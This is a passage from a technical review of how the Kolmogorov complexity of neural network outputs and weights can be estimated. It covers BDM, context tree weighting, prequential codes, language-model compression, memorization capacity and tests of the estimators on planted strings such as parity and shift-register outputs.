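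The constant matters more in practice when BDM is applied to truth tables of 128 bits. Adding ten bits to every CTM value would not change the ranking of 12-bit strings, but it would add ten bits to the BDM score of a function with one distinct block and 60 bits to the score of a function with six. Rankings of seven-input functions can therefore depend on a constant that nobody knows how to set.

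### BDM in studies of trained networks

Two recent deep learning studies apply BDM to weights rather than outputs. They rely on a second CTM table, which covers square grids of up to 4 by 4 bits and comes from Turing machines whose heads move in two dimensions.

Sakabe, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, studied networks in which every weight has one of two values. They trained networks of five sizes, 200 times each, to recognize handwritten digits in images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. During training, they cut each weight matrix into 4 by 4 blocks and computed both BDM and the entropy of the blocks, which depends only on how often each block occurs. At every size, BDM correlated more strongly with the training loss than entropy did.

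Sakabe and colleagues interpret this as support for the view that learning is a form of algorithmic compression, but there is a simpler explanation. There are 65,536 possible 4 by 4 blocks, and the first layer of the smallest network has only 50, so few blocks are likely to repeat. Entropy can then hardly change during training, even if the contents of the blocks do. BDM also depends on those contents, so it might respond to something as basic as a growing imbalance between the two weight values. Comparing BDM with a measure of that imbalance would help to separate the two explanations. Sakabe and colleagues also averaged the measurements over each pass through the training data and smoothed them, which tends to strengthen correlations between any two quantities that change steadily during training.

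Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, extended the approach to ordinary weights. They argue that plain BDM does not scale to modern networks, partly because reducing each weight to its sign discards most of the information. Their version, QuBD, rounds each weight to a whole number and writes it in binary. With four bits, for example, 13 becomes 1101. The first bits of all the weights form one grid, the second bits another, and so on. QuBD computes BDM for each grid and adds the results.

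They used this measure to study networks with up to a billion weights. Complexity fell as the networks learned and rose when they began to overfit. It also tracked grokking, the delayed generalization that DeMoss and colleagues had studied with bzip2. In 100 pretrained image models, most of the reduction relative to random weights was in the first bits, which determine a weight's approximate size. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues suggest using this to decide how many bits to keep when compressing a trained network.

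Splitting the weights into several grids preserves more information, but each grid still uses the same small table. A layer with four million weights has 250,000 blocks per grid, enough for nearly all 65,536 patterns to appear if the bits are random. The sum of their CTM values is then almost fixed, so the score varies mainly with how evenly the patterns occur. QuBD therefore behaves much like a statistical measure in large layers, unless training removes many patterns altogether.

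Neither study directly shows whether the networks compute simple functions. Reordering the hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged but can change the BDM score, because it moves weights into different blocks.

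## Predictive models as compressors

A model that predicts the next symbol of a string can also compress the string, and better predictions produce a shorter result. The compressed length is therefore another estimate of the string's complexity. The model can be as small as two counters or as large as a language model with billions of parameters, and this choice affects what the estimate means.

### From probabilities to bits

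Arithmetic coding converts a model's predictions into bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each symbol, multiplies the interval's width by the probability the model gave that symbol. The range coding in LZMA also narrows an interval this way.

Suppose a model always gives 0 a probability of 0.75, and the string is 001. The two zeros shrink the interval to 0–0.75 and then to 0–0.5625. The 1 keeps the top quarter of what is left, from about 0.42 to 0.5625. The encoder needs enough binary digits to specify a range inside this interval. The digits 0111 are enough, because every number that begins 0.0111 in binary lies between 0.4375 and 0.5. A decoder with the same model can retrace these steps.

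The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, here 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.14. Narrower intervals take more digits to specify, and a symbol with probability p adds about −log2 p bits. Rounding adds at most about two bits in total, however long the string is. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that, conversely, any compressor defines a predictor. Each extra bit that a symbol adds to the compressed length halves the probability the predictor gives that symbol.

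### Two-part and prequential codes

The decoder needs the same model as the encoder, and there are two main ways to provide it. In a two-part code, the sender describes the model and then sends the data encoded with it:

total length = L(model) + the sum of −log2 p(symbol) over the data.

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and encode the data with it. A more complicated model is therefore worth using only if it saves more bits on the data than its longer description adds.

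In a prequential code, the sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and learning rule. The sender encodes the first symbol with the untrained model, both update the model on that symbol, and they repeat this for each later symbol. The sender therefore never has to describe the trained model, but the early symbols take extra bits because the model still predicts them poorly.

The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator is a simple prequential code. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it assigns a probability of (*a* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next symbol being 0 (*Adaptive Context Tree Weighting*, 2012). It can also keep separate counts for each context, meaning the symbol or symbols just before the one being predicted.

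| String | Context | Probability of each symbol in turn | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | none | 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8, 9/10, 11/12, 13/14, 15/16 | 2.35 |
| 01010101 | none | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2, 5/12, 1/2, 7/16 | 9.87 |
| 01010101 | previous symbol | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 5/6, 5/6, 7/8 | 4.55 |

Without context, the estimator depends only on the numbers of zeros and ones, so it uses more bits to encode 01010101 than the eight needed to write it out. If it keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, the alternation soon becomes predictable. The first symbol has no predecessor and takes one bit.

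Learning the counts adds only a few bits. For a 128-bit string, a bound in *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) works out to at most 4.5 bits more than the best fixed probability chosen in hindsight. The constant function takes about 4.3 bits, and a truth table with 64 zeros and 64 ones takes about 132 without context.

### Context tree weighting

Longer contexts can reveal more patterns, but each context needs its own counts, which start from nothing. Context tree weighting (CTW) avoids having to choose one length by averaging over all of them up to a maximum. For a context s, it combines the KT probability of the symbols that followed s with the probability obtained by splitting s into two longer contexts, 0s and 1s:

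P(s) = ½ P_KT(s) + ½ P(0s) × P(1s).

At the maximum depth, P(s) is just P_KT(s). The value for the empty context is the probability of the string.

For the string 01010101 and a maximum depth of one, context tree weighting (CTW) averages two KT estimates of the probability of the last seven symbols, about 0.0024 without context and 0.0854 with the previous symbol as context. The average is 0.044, or 4.5 bits, and the first symbol brings the total to 5.5 bits. This is about one bit more than the code length with the right context length chosen in advance, because CTW gives that choice half the weight. With a maximum depth of five, CTW averages the probabilities from 458,330 ways of splitting the contexts, giving more weight to simpler ones.

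The method also works for networks with more than two output classes. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) gives the KT formula for any finite alphabet. With ten classes, the probability of a class is its count plus ½, divided by the total count plus 5.

An important advantage of CTW over K_LZ is that it gives real code lengths, because its probabilities over all strings of a given length add up to 1. If CTW assigns a truth table 15 bits, the decoder can recover the table from a description of about 15 bits, which a K_LZ value of 15 bits does not guarantee.

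CTW still depends on the order of the inputs. The function that copies the seventh input has the string 0101…, which CTW encodes in 8.6 bits with one symbol of context. The function that copies the sixth input has the string 0011 repeated, which takes 135 bits with one symbol of context but 15.3 with two. Predicting every switch between 0 and 1 takes four symbols of context for the fifth input and eight for the fourth. A study that uses CTW therefore has to account for the truth-table order when setting the maximum depth.

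It is also less efficient than LZ76 at exploiting a long exact repeat. If the second half of a truth table repeats an irregular first half, a context long enough to be unique has occurred only once before, so the KT estimator gives the symbol that followed it a probability of 3/4. Each copied symbol then typically takes at least about 0.4 bits to encode, or 27 bits for 64 symbols, whereas LZ76 can copy almost the whole half in one phrase.

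CTW has a theoretical guarantee similar to that of LZ76. *Universal Estimation of Directed Information* (2012) describes CTW as universal for stationary Markov processes that meet two further conditions, meaning its code length per symbol approaches the entropy rate. A truth table is not the output of such a process, so the guarantee does not apply here, just as it did not for LZ76.

### Neural networks as coders of image labels

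Unlike a file compressor, a prequential code built on a neural network can learn how labels depend on images, so it can estimate K(labels | images).

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) established this use of the code. The sender and receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first batch of labels as if all ten classes were equally likely. Both then train a network on that batch, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on all the batches so far and repeat until every label is sent. They use the same random seed so that their networks are identical. Blier and Ollivier compared the result with other codes on 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10).

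| Code | MNIST labels (thousand bits) | CIFAR-10 labels (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All classes equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The variational code encodes the weights with limited precision. It beat both two-part codes in the table but did much worse than the prequential code, which used about 0.07 bits per MNIST label. Describing these labels with a network therefore takes far less information than the number of weights suggests.

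The 4,100 bits (about 512 bytes) do not include the program that defines and trains the network, and that program is longer than 512 bytes. The true labels are still clearly compressible, because the 195,000 bits saved are enough to hold a 24-kilobyte program. Random labels cannot be compressed this way, since almost every random sequence has close to the maximum complexity.

The same procedure could score a trained classifier if the network's own outputs replaced the true labels. But it would work badly on a seven-input truth table, because networks predict poorly when they have seen few examples. In one CIFAR-10 run, the code length per label fell below that of guessing after 1,000 images, but the total code length stayed above it until 5,000. A table with 128 entries would probably end before the total fell below that of guessing. Blier and Ollivier reduced the problem by switching between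 models during encoding.

Prequential codes also provide a way to measure what the network has learned. The prequential length minus the code length of the labels under the final network represents the information about the labels that the weights contain. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this difference the regret in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* and prove that, under one condition, its average is at least the average description length of the final weights. That description uses a code based on how often the training procedure produces each set of weights, rather than the shortest program on a universal computer.

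The condition is demanding because the final network must assign the training labels at least as much probability as someone could after seeing only the images and the final weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check this directly, and that it fails when a network strongly memorizes its labels. With ordinary 32-bit weights, changing even one label would usually change the final weights slightly. The weights would then almost identify the labels, so the condition would require the network to fit all of them at once nearly perfectly.

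Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Some correlation is to be expected because the regret is calculated in a similar way to the gap. It adds up the losses on examples the network has not yet trained on and subtracts the final loss on the training data.

### Language models and the missing parameters

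Pretrained language models compress data well. Delétang and colleagues used arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. This reduced patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC.

These figures exclude the size of the model. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size, but its parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Including them raises the compressed size to 1,408.9 per cent of the original. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the same file, compressed the whole file to 17.0 per cent without its parameters and 17.7 per cent with them.

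A code length from a pretrained model is therefore an upper bound on K(x | model), up to a constant, not on K(x). To bound K(x), one has to add a description of the model:

K(x) ≤ code length + K(model) + a constant.

Leaving out K(model), like leaving out gzip's decoder, does not change the ranking of strings, but what the model learned in training can. Its 14 gigabytes of parameters can store far more specific strings than a few kilobytes of decompression software can. If a model has memorized the opening digits of π, for example, they will look simple, while an equally regular sequence missing from its training data may look random.

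Training data can greatly affect how well a model compresses. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia text, expanded the photographs to 216 per cent of their original size, while Llama 2 reduced them to 53 per cent. The score for a truth table written as zeros and ones would also depend on what similar text the model was trained on.

Training the model during compression avoids both problems. Hurwitz and colleagues describe NNCP, which works this way and is one of the leading programs in a public benchmark for compressing Wikipedia. The receiver repeats the training, so the compressed file contains no weights. The disadvantage is the computing time both sides spend on training.

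### Measuring memorization

For some questions, complexity relative to a trained model is exactly what is needed. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count a string as memorized to the extent that a trained model shortens its description. To separate memorization from general knowledge, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the data in general:

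unintended memorization = K(x | reference) − K(x | reference and trained model).

They estimate each term from likelihoods. The first is −log2 of the probability that the reference gives x. The second uses the higher of the two models' probabilities for x. For example, a trained model that can add gets little credit for a correct sum, because the reference can predict it too.

Morris and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the data set grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

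The estimate is unusually reliable for random sequences. Almost all of them have a complexity close to 704 bits, so the first term is effectively known. The model's code length can only overestimate the second term, so the difference cannot overstate how much the model has stored. On ordinary text, both terms are upper bounds with unknown errors, so their difference may be too high or too low. The result also depends on the reference, since a weak one would make general knowledge look like memorization.

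### A compression theory of simplicity bias

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict which features of the data a network will rely on. They treat the network as if it chose the rule p with the smallest expected total description length for N training examples:

total = L(p) + N × (average bits per label under p).

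L(p) is a fixed cost, while the cost of the labels grows with N. A simple rule that predicts fairly well therefore wins when data are scarce, and a more complex rule that predicts better wins later. The switch comes at

N = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) ÷ (bits it saves per label).

Marty and colleagues tested this by training a network to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour did so 75 per cent of the time. Encoding a label takes 0.81 bits using the colour rule alone, and almost none using the shape. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 1,230 images, so in this case more data helps it drop an unreliable shortcut.

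Another experiment reversed the effect of more data. The shape now gave the right label only 85 per cent of the time. The images belonged to two equally common groups in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone could not predict the label. A watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels along one edge, identified the group, and together with the colour it determined the label exactly. To use it, a network had to learn 100 patterns, 50 for each group. The theory predicts that networks rely on shape at intermediate data sizes and switch to the watermark when they have enough data. A network trained on more images could then do worse on new images without these watermarks.

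To make numerical predictions, Marty and colleagues had to estimate L for each feature:

1. Shuffle all the other features so that only the chosen one can predict the label.
2. Train new networks on larger and larger samples of these images, and measure their loss on images they have not seen.
3. Add up how far the loss lies above its final level. This total, the prequential length minus the final loss, is the estimate of L.
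4. Repeat the calculation at earlier stopping points, since a network may learn a feature only partly.

They measured the code length per label on the original images, where all the features were present, and calculated where the rule with the shortest code changed from one feature to another. Separately, they trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on the original images at many sample sizes. They placed the observed switch where shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

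In both experiments, the predicted and observed switches coincided. Marty and colleagues then varied how well each feature predicted the label and the number of watermark patterns. A less reliable colour should lead to an earlier switch to shape, and more patterns should delay the switch to the watermark. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed sample sizes were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976.

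The theory is less accurate about how the change happens. It predicts a sudden jump, but the networks switched gradually, probably because a network can use some of both features. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate rules each use a separate set of features, whereas features in real data are often only partly predictive and hard to separate. They used small networks and simple images because each estimate of L requires training many networks from scratch.

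### Measuring networks with networks

The success of these predictions does not show that networks prefer functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. Marty and colleagues estimate L from how many examples a network needs to learn a feature, using the same kind of network whose preferences they want to predict. They acknowledge that their approach treats a rule as simple if it can be learned quickly, and that L depends on the learning algorithm. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) similarly treats prequential length as the information in a data set relative to a learning algorithm.

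A one-line program computes parity, but a neural prequential code would need about one bit per label if its network failed to learn parity from examples, and so would rate it as complex. Using that score to show that networks learn simple functions more easily would be circular, because the score already defines simple functions as the ones networks learn easily.

Marty and colleagues measured how networks learn each feature separately and correctly predicted what networks do when several features compete. The prediction could have failed, so its success is evidence that networks trade off how hard a rule is to learn against how accurate it is, as a two-part code does. Connecting that difficulty to Kolmogorov complexity would require an independent estimate of L. CTW or LZ76 could supply one for truth tables, though both miss many regularities. An estimate from a network with a very different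 architecture would be only partly independent.

### Complexity for observers with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity allows the shortest program to run for any length of time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask what an observer with limited computing time could learn from data. Among all probability models that run within T steps, they take the program P that minimizes

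|P| + the expected value of −log2 P(X),

where X is a random source, such as the process that generated a whole data set. The length of this program is the epiplexity of X, which measures its learnable structure. The second term is its time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program describes a fair coin. A constant string has little of either.

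Pseudorandom strings have low Kolmogorov complexity, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. If a compressor fails to shorten such a string, the compressed length greatly overestimates the string's Kolmogorov complexity but accurately estimates its entropy for a polynomial-time observer.

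They illustrate the distinction between entropy and epiplexity by training language models to predict the state of a cellular automaton with 64 cells after 48 steps. They used three rules, all of which have very short programs. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, which indicates high entropy and little epiplexity. With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, which indicates substantial epiplexity.

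Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Entropy and epiplexity were both higher when the position came first, because it is harder to work out the moves from the position than the position from the moves. Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same for both orders.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in two ways. The simpler method, which Marty and colleagues use for L, takes the area between the loss curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues warn that this is not rigorous, since subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound. It also doesn't guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit. The more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on synthetic data from a teacher network, and the code length grows with the difference between the two networks' predictions.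 The simpler method usually gave estimates several times larger, but the two methods ranked data sets similarly. Requential coding typically took two to ten times as long.

Epiplexity alone cannot replace K in studies of simplicity bias, because it is very low for both constant and random functions. The sum of epiplexity and entropy is a closer substitute, and it makes explicit that a function with a short but slow program may count as complex.

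### Small weights and short programs

A theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* offers a different link between networks and programs. For a computable function f, it considers every network of a certain kind that computes f and takes the one with the smallest weights. The size of the weights is ‖θ‖_p^p, the sum of their absolute values raised to a power p of at least 1. As K(f) grows without limit,

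minimum ‖θ‖_p^p ÷ δ^p ~ K(f) ÷ log2 K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. Here δ is the smallest nonzero size a weight can have.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the nonzero weights. Each nonzero weight adds at least δ^p to the norm, so a small norm allows only a small number of them, say m. Recording each position takes about log2 m bits, so the whole network can be described in about m log2 m bits. In the other direction, the proof stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights and adds a small circuit to run it.

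The theorem requires networks that can run any program. These are transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, gain memory at each step, and use fixed-precision weights and exact internal arithmetic. The ordinary networks in the seven-input studies do not meet these conditions.

The limit is also far from practical sizes. For a program of a million bits, K/log2 K is about 50,000, but the formula in the proof uses about 375,000 nonzero weights just to store the program. For 128 bits, the formula takes the logarithm of a number below 1 and gives no usable answer. A better construction might do well at these sizes, but the theorem does not provide one.

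The theorem also does not explain why randomly drawn weights would favour simple functions. The same paper examines networks of growing size whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. The theorem describes the smallest possible weights for a function, and training may not find them. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) reports this difficulty for a training objective based on description length. The objective favoured a simple solution that generalized well on an algorithmic task, but standard training methods failed to reach such a solution from random starting weights.

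## Evidence from strings of known structure

A high complexity estimate could mean that a network's output is complex or that the estimator failed to detect a pattern in it. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by testing the estimator on strings they generated with a short program.

### What an estimator has to pass

Studies of simplicity bias need an estimator to pass four tests:

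1. If a string has a short known description, its score should be close to the length of that description.
2. Random strings should score high.
3. Strings of intermediate complexity should come out in the right order.
4. The ranking should agree with rankings from estimators that work on other principles.

An estimator needs to be tested on more than one kind of string, because one that always returned the string's length would score random strings correctly, and one that always returned zero would do well on constant strings.

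The "known complexity" of a planted string is usually the length of the program that generated it, which is only an upper bound. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) describes a search that found a 74.5-bit program for 500 successive states of the centre cell in Rule 30, a chaotic cellular automaton. An estimate of 500 bits would therefore be far too high, but nobody can certify that 74.5 bits is the minimum.

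Counting also gives a lower bound on complexity for almost all strings in a large family. There are about 1.43 trillion 128-bit strings with exactly eight ones, a number whose log2 is 40.4. One can describe such a string by giving the number of ones and the string's position in the list of all strings with that many ones. *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) uses this code as an example of a computable upper bound on K. For these strings, the code takes about 47 bits, plus a fixed decoder. Fewer than one in a thousand of them can have a program shorter than 30 bits, so almost all have a complexity of at least 30 bits and at most about 47 bits plus the length of the decoder.

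Strings with a fixed number of ones can also test an estimator in the middle of the complexity scale. By the same calculation, identifying a 128-bit string among all those with the same number of ones takes about 66 bits for 16 ones, 100 bits for 32 ones and 124 bits for 64 ones. A good estimator should nearly always rank random strings from these three groups in that order.

### Planted strings of 128 bits

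The table shows the results of four estimators on strings as long as a seven-input truth table. The KT column gives the code length from KT counts with the best context of up to two symbols. CTW would produce a slightly longer code.

| String | Short description | K_LZ | KT counts (bits) | BDM | DEFLATE data (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | fixed rule | 7 | 4.3 | 28.9 | 4 |
| 0101… | fixed rule | 21 | 8.6 | 30.3 | 4 |
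| Parity | fixed rule | 91 | 98 | 114 to 150 | 13 |
| Eight scattered ones | 47 bits | 63 | 47 | at least 157 | 18 |
| Shift-register output | 12 bits | at least 140 | about 130 | at least 256 | 18 to 20 |
| Typical coin tosses | 128 bits | up to 179 | about 130 | at least 256 | 18 to 20 |

All four estimators handle the constant and alternating strings well. In the string with eight scattered ones, the ones separate runs of 9, 21, 3, 14, 30, 6, 18, 11 and 8 zeros. KT counts give almost exactly the length of its 47-bit description. Its K_LZ is 63, or 45 on the rescaled axis used in tests of simplicity bias. DEFLATE finds no repeated stretch of three bytes, so it gives this string the same size as some coin-toss strings.

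The truth table of parity is the Thue–Morse word, which is built by repeatedly appending a copy with every bit flipped. The word never contains three equal symbols in a row, so the 42 of its 128 symbols that follow a doubled pair are predictable. KT counts save bits on these symbols but do not capture the overall rule. Both K_LZ and KT counts rank parity as more complex than the string with eight scattered ones, although parity probably has the shorter program. BDM gives the more plausible order.

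BDM still overestimates the complexity of the parity string, because it counts each of the four distinct 12-bit blocks separately even though one is another with every bit flipped. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of the method and proposes a version that describes some blocks, or the programs that produce them, in terms of others. The paper proves that finding the best set of shared descriptions is NP-hard, so exact answers are likely to be impractical for large inputs. The proposed version also needs tables of conditional complexity, which take much more computation to produce than the existing table.

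A shift register is a simple pseudorandom generator. In one seven-bit version, each new bit is the XOR of the bits six and seven places back. There are 18 choices of which earlier bits to XOR that make the output go through all 127 nonzero seven-bit patterns before repeating. Each choice can start from any of the 127 patterns, which gives 2,286 possible outputs, so 12 bits are enough to identify one.

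LZ76 cannot compress this output. No seven-bit pattern occurs twice, so a copy can cover at most six symbols and a phrase at most seven. The first phrase has only one symbol, so the string needs at least 20 phrases and K_LZ is at least 140. The string's ten 12-bit blocks are also all different, so BDM adds a separate complexity value for each. The KT counts of zeros and ones are nearly equal in every short context.

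De Bruijn words cause the same failure. A de Bruijn word of order seven has 128 bits and contains every seven-bit pattern exactly once if its end is joined to its beginning. A simple rule generates one of them by starting with seven zeros and then repeatedly adding a 1, or a 0 if the 1 would repeat a seven-bit pattern. There are 2^64 de Bruijn words of this order, so 64 bits are enough to specify any of them to a fixed decoder. The argument about copies also applies here, so every such word has a K_LZ of at least 140.

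### What happens as the planted strings grow

Longer strings help with parity but not with shift registers. Kutsukake, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) prove in *On repetitiveness measures of Thue-Morse words* that a close relative of LZ76 splits the Thue–Morse word of length 2^n into exactly 2n phrases. LZ76 never needs more phrases than this variant, because it also adds a new symbol after each copy. For parity of 20 inputs, a string of about a million bits, K_LZ is therefore at most 800. This is still too high for a string that a one-line program can generate, but less than a thousandth of the string's length.

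A 20-bit shift register can also produce a million-bit string in which no 20-bit pattern repeats. About 40 bits specify the register's settings and starting state. Each phrase has at most 20 symbols and adds 20 points to K_LZ, so the score is at least the string's length, about a million. Any plausible decoder is far too short to explain the difference between this score and the 40-bit description.

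Random sources with known entropy rates provide another test, because a typical long output has a complexity close to its length times the entropy rate. Estevez-Rams and colleagues simulated 50 sequences of 100,000 tosses for each of four coins, which landed heads with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. They normalized the LZ76 counts by the counts for high-scoring strings they had constructed. After they fitted a correction for finite length, the estimates were within 2 per cent of the true rate for every coin except the most biased one. They were also within 2 per cent for a two-state source, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next symbol.

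These results support using LZ76 on long random sequences with statistical patterns. The correction depends on how the score changes with length, so a researcher cannot fit it to a single 128-bit truth table.

### Benchmarks with known generating programs

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a larger collection of planted strings to test language models. The strings came from programs sampled from a small language for creating sequences of numbers, such as ranges and repetitions, and then reversing, filtering or combining them. The sequences averaged 76 bytes. A model had to write a short program that reproduced a given sequence exactly. Each program can be checked by running it, so a wrong one cannot count as a successful compression.

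In one example, a 74-byte sequence (592 bits) combines a list of arbitrary numbers with several regular ranges. Gzip makes it longer. A language model with arithmetic coding compresses it to 416 bits, not counting the model's weights, and a program in the benchmark's language produces it in 320 bits. In that program, 181 bits list the arbitrary numbers, and the rest describe the ranges and how to join everything.

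| Model | Correct programs on synthetic data | Length of correct programs ÷ gzip length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder, 8 billion parameters | 92.5% | 0.56 |

Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder on a million pairs of programs and sequences from the same generator. Its correct programs were on average 44 per cent shorter than the gzip output, so gzip substantially overestimated the complexity of many of these sequences. Part of SeqCoder's advantage comes from the benchmark's language, which has short instructions for the patterns that appear in its sequences. SeqCoder almost never wrote a correct program for real audio, text or DNA.

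GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models. They also wrote general Python programs, which have more overhead than programs in the special language. In a sample of their correct answers for natural data, more than 95 per cent just wrote out the input in some form. The length of a correct program is therefore a useful complexity estimate only if the program is shorter than the string.

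Silva builds this requirement into a program-search system called OMNIS. It accepts a program if the program is shorter than the observed data and predicts a later part of the sequence that was withheld from the search. OMNIS tried 3,914 candidate sequences, made from integer sequences and cellular automata, and found acceptable programs for 2,383. Many candidates were duplicates, and it found programs for 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences. As a check, Silva shuffled 201 irregular sequences, and OMNIS accepted no programs for them.

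These results show that direct search can find short descriptions of chaotic strings, but the search depends on its instruction set. The Rule 30 program uses bitwise operations on a 512-bit word, and Rule 30 was one of the targets used to develop the system. Like a failed compression, a failed search does not show that a string is complex.

Cellular automata also need care as test cases, because a rule known for complex behaviour can produce a trivial string. Silva notes that Rule 110, for example, produces a centre column of all ones when it starts from a single live cell. The 256 simplest rules produce only 35 distinct centre columns, so a benchmark that counts each rule separately would give some easy strings far too much weight.

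Silva, Pinho and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Complexity Analysis of Turing Machine tapes with Fixed Algorithmic Complexity*, used the tapes of Turing machines with a fixed number of states and symbols as strings of known structure. With ten states and two symbols there are 60^20 possible rule tables, so 119 bits are enough to identify a machine. They changed the rules at random and kept changes that made the tape harder for a Markov model to compress. The compressed size rose by as much as 55 bits on average, although the rule tables stayed the same size.

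This apparent failure of the compressor may partly reflect a real increase in the complexity of some tapes, within the limit set by the rule table. The tapes also became shorter, averaging as few as 111 symbols, and writing out a tape of that length takes fewer bits than specifying a ten-state machine.

Silva and colleagues also compared the Markov model with BDM on tapes from 10,000 machines. BDM gave much lower normalized scores, which they attribute to the fact that BDM is based on small Turing machines. Repetition could explain much of the difference, since BDM adds very little to its estimate for repeated blocks. The two normalized scores are also on different scales, so the lower one is not necessarily more accurate.

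### Sampling every level of complexity

Planted strings test estimators only on patterns that somebody thought of. Random sampling avoids this problem but produces almost only complex strings. Among 200-bit strings, fewer than one in 2^100 has a description shorter than 100 bits. To sample the rare simple strings as well, Erturk and colleagues adapted a method for counting RNA sequences that fold into the same shape.

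Their sampler works with any estimator:

1. Choose a series of complexity thresholds and keep one string for each. A string's score must not exceed its threshold.
2. Flip a random bit in each string. Undo the flip if it takes the score above the threshold.
3. Compare strings at neighbouring thresholds. If the string at the higher threshold also satisfies the lower one, swap the two.
4. Record how often this condition holds. This fraction estimates how many of the strings allowed by the higher threshold also satisfy the lower one.
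5. Multiply the fractions, starting from the top, to estimate the share of all strings below each threshold.

If each fraction is about 1 per cent, for example, ten thresholds are enough to reach strings that make up one part in 10^20. The swaps help because simple strings can differ in many bits. A walk that flips one bit at a time cannot go from all zeros to all ones without passing through more complex strings, but a swap can bring in a string reached by another route.

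Erturk and colleagues checked the sampler against exact results for 30-bit strings. They computed the LZ76, LZ78 and CTW scores of all 2^30 (about a billion) strings and compared the distributions with those from ten sampler runs. The sampler matched the exact distributions across the whole range, and its errors shrank as the runs grew from 10,000 to a million steps. They did not report this check for block entropy or BDM.

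At 200 bits, another algorithm can calculate the exact LZ78 distribution. The sampler followed this distribution over most of the range but underestimated the number of simple strings. Erturk and colleagues proved that a slightly modified sampler eventually converges, but they have no useful bound on how long this takes. The sampler's results for simple strings are therefore less certain for LZ78 and for BDM, where it has similar problems.

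The distributions test each estimator's scale, because with an ideal measure the number of strings should roughly double for each extra bit of complexity. CTW comes very close, with a fitted curve that grows by a factor of 2^1.01 per bit. The LZ76 and LZ78 distributions have a nearly exponential part at lower complexities but bend into a bell-like peak near the top. This agrees with the earlier finding that K_LZ stretches out the scores of the most complex strings.

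The CTW distribution also has unexplained, regularly spaced spikes, which appear in every run and in the exact 30-bit results. They are small compared with the overall trend, but someone who plots networks by CTW complexity could mistake one for a property of the networks.

### Weighting complexity levels equally

Erturk and colleagues used the sampler for uniform complexity weighting, which gives every complexity level the same total probability and chooses uniformly among the strings within a level. If the number of strings doubles with each extra bit of complexity, each string's probability is proportional to 2^−K. The weighting therefore resembles the distribution that the theory of simplicity bias predicts for random networks, and it tests estimators on the kinds of strings that matter for those networks.

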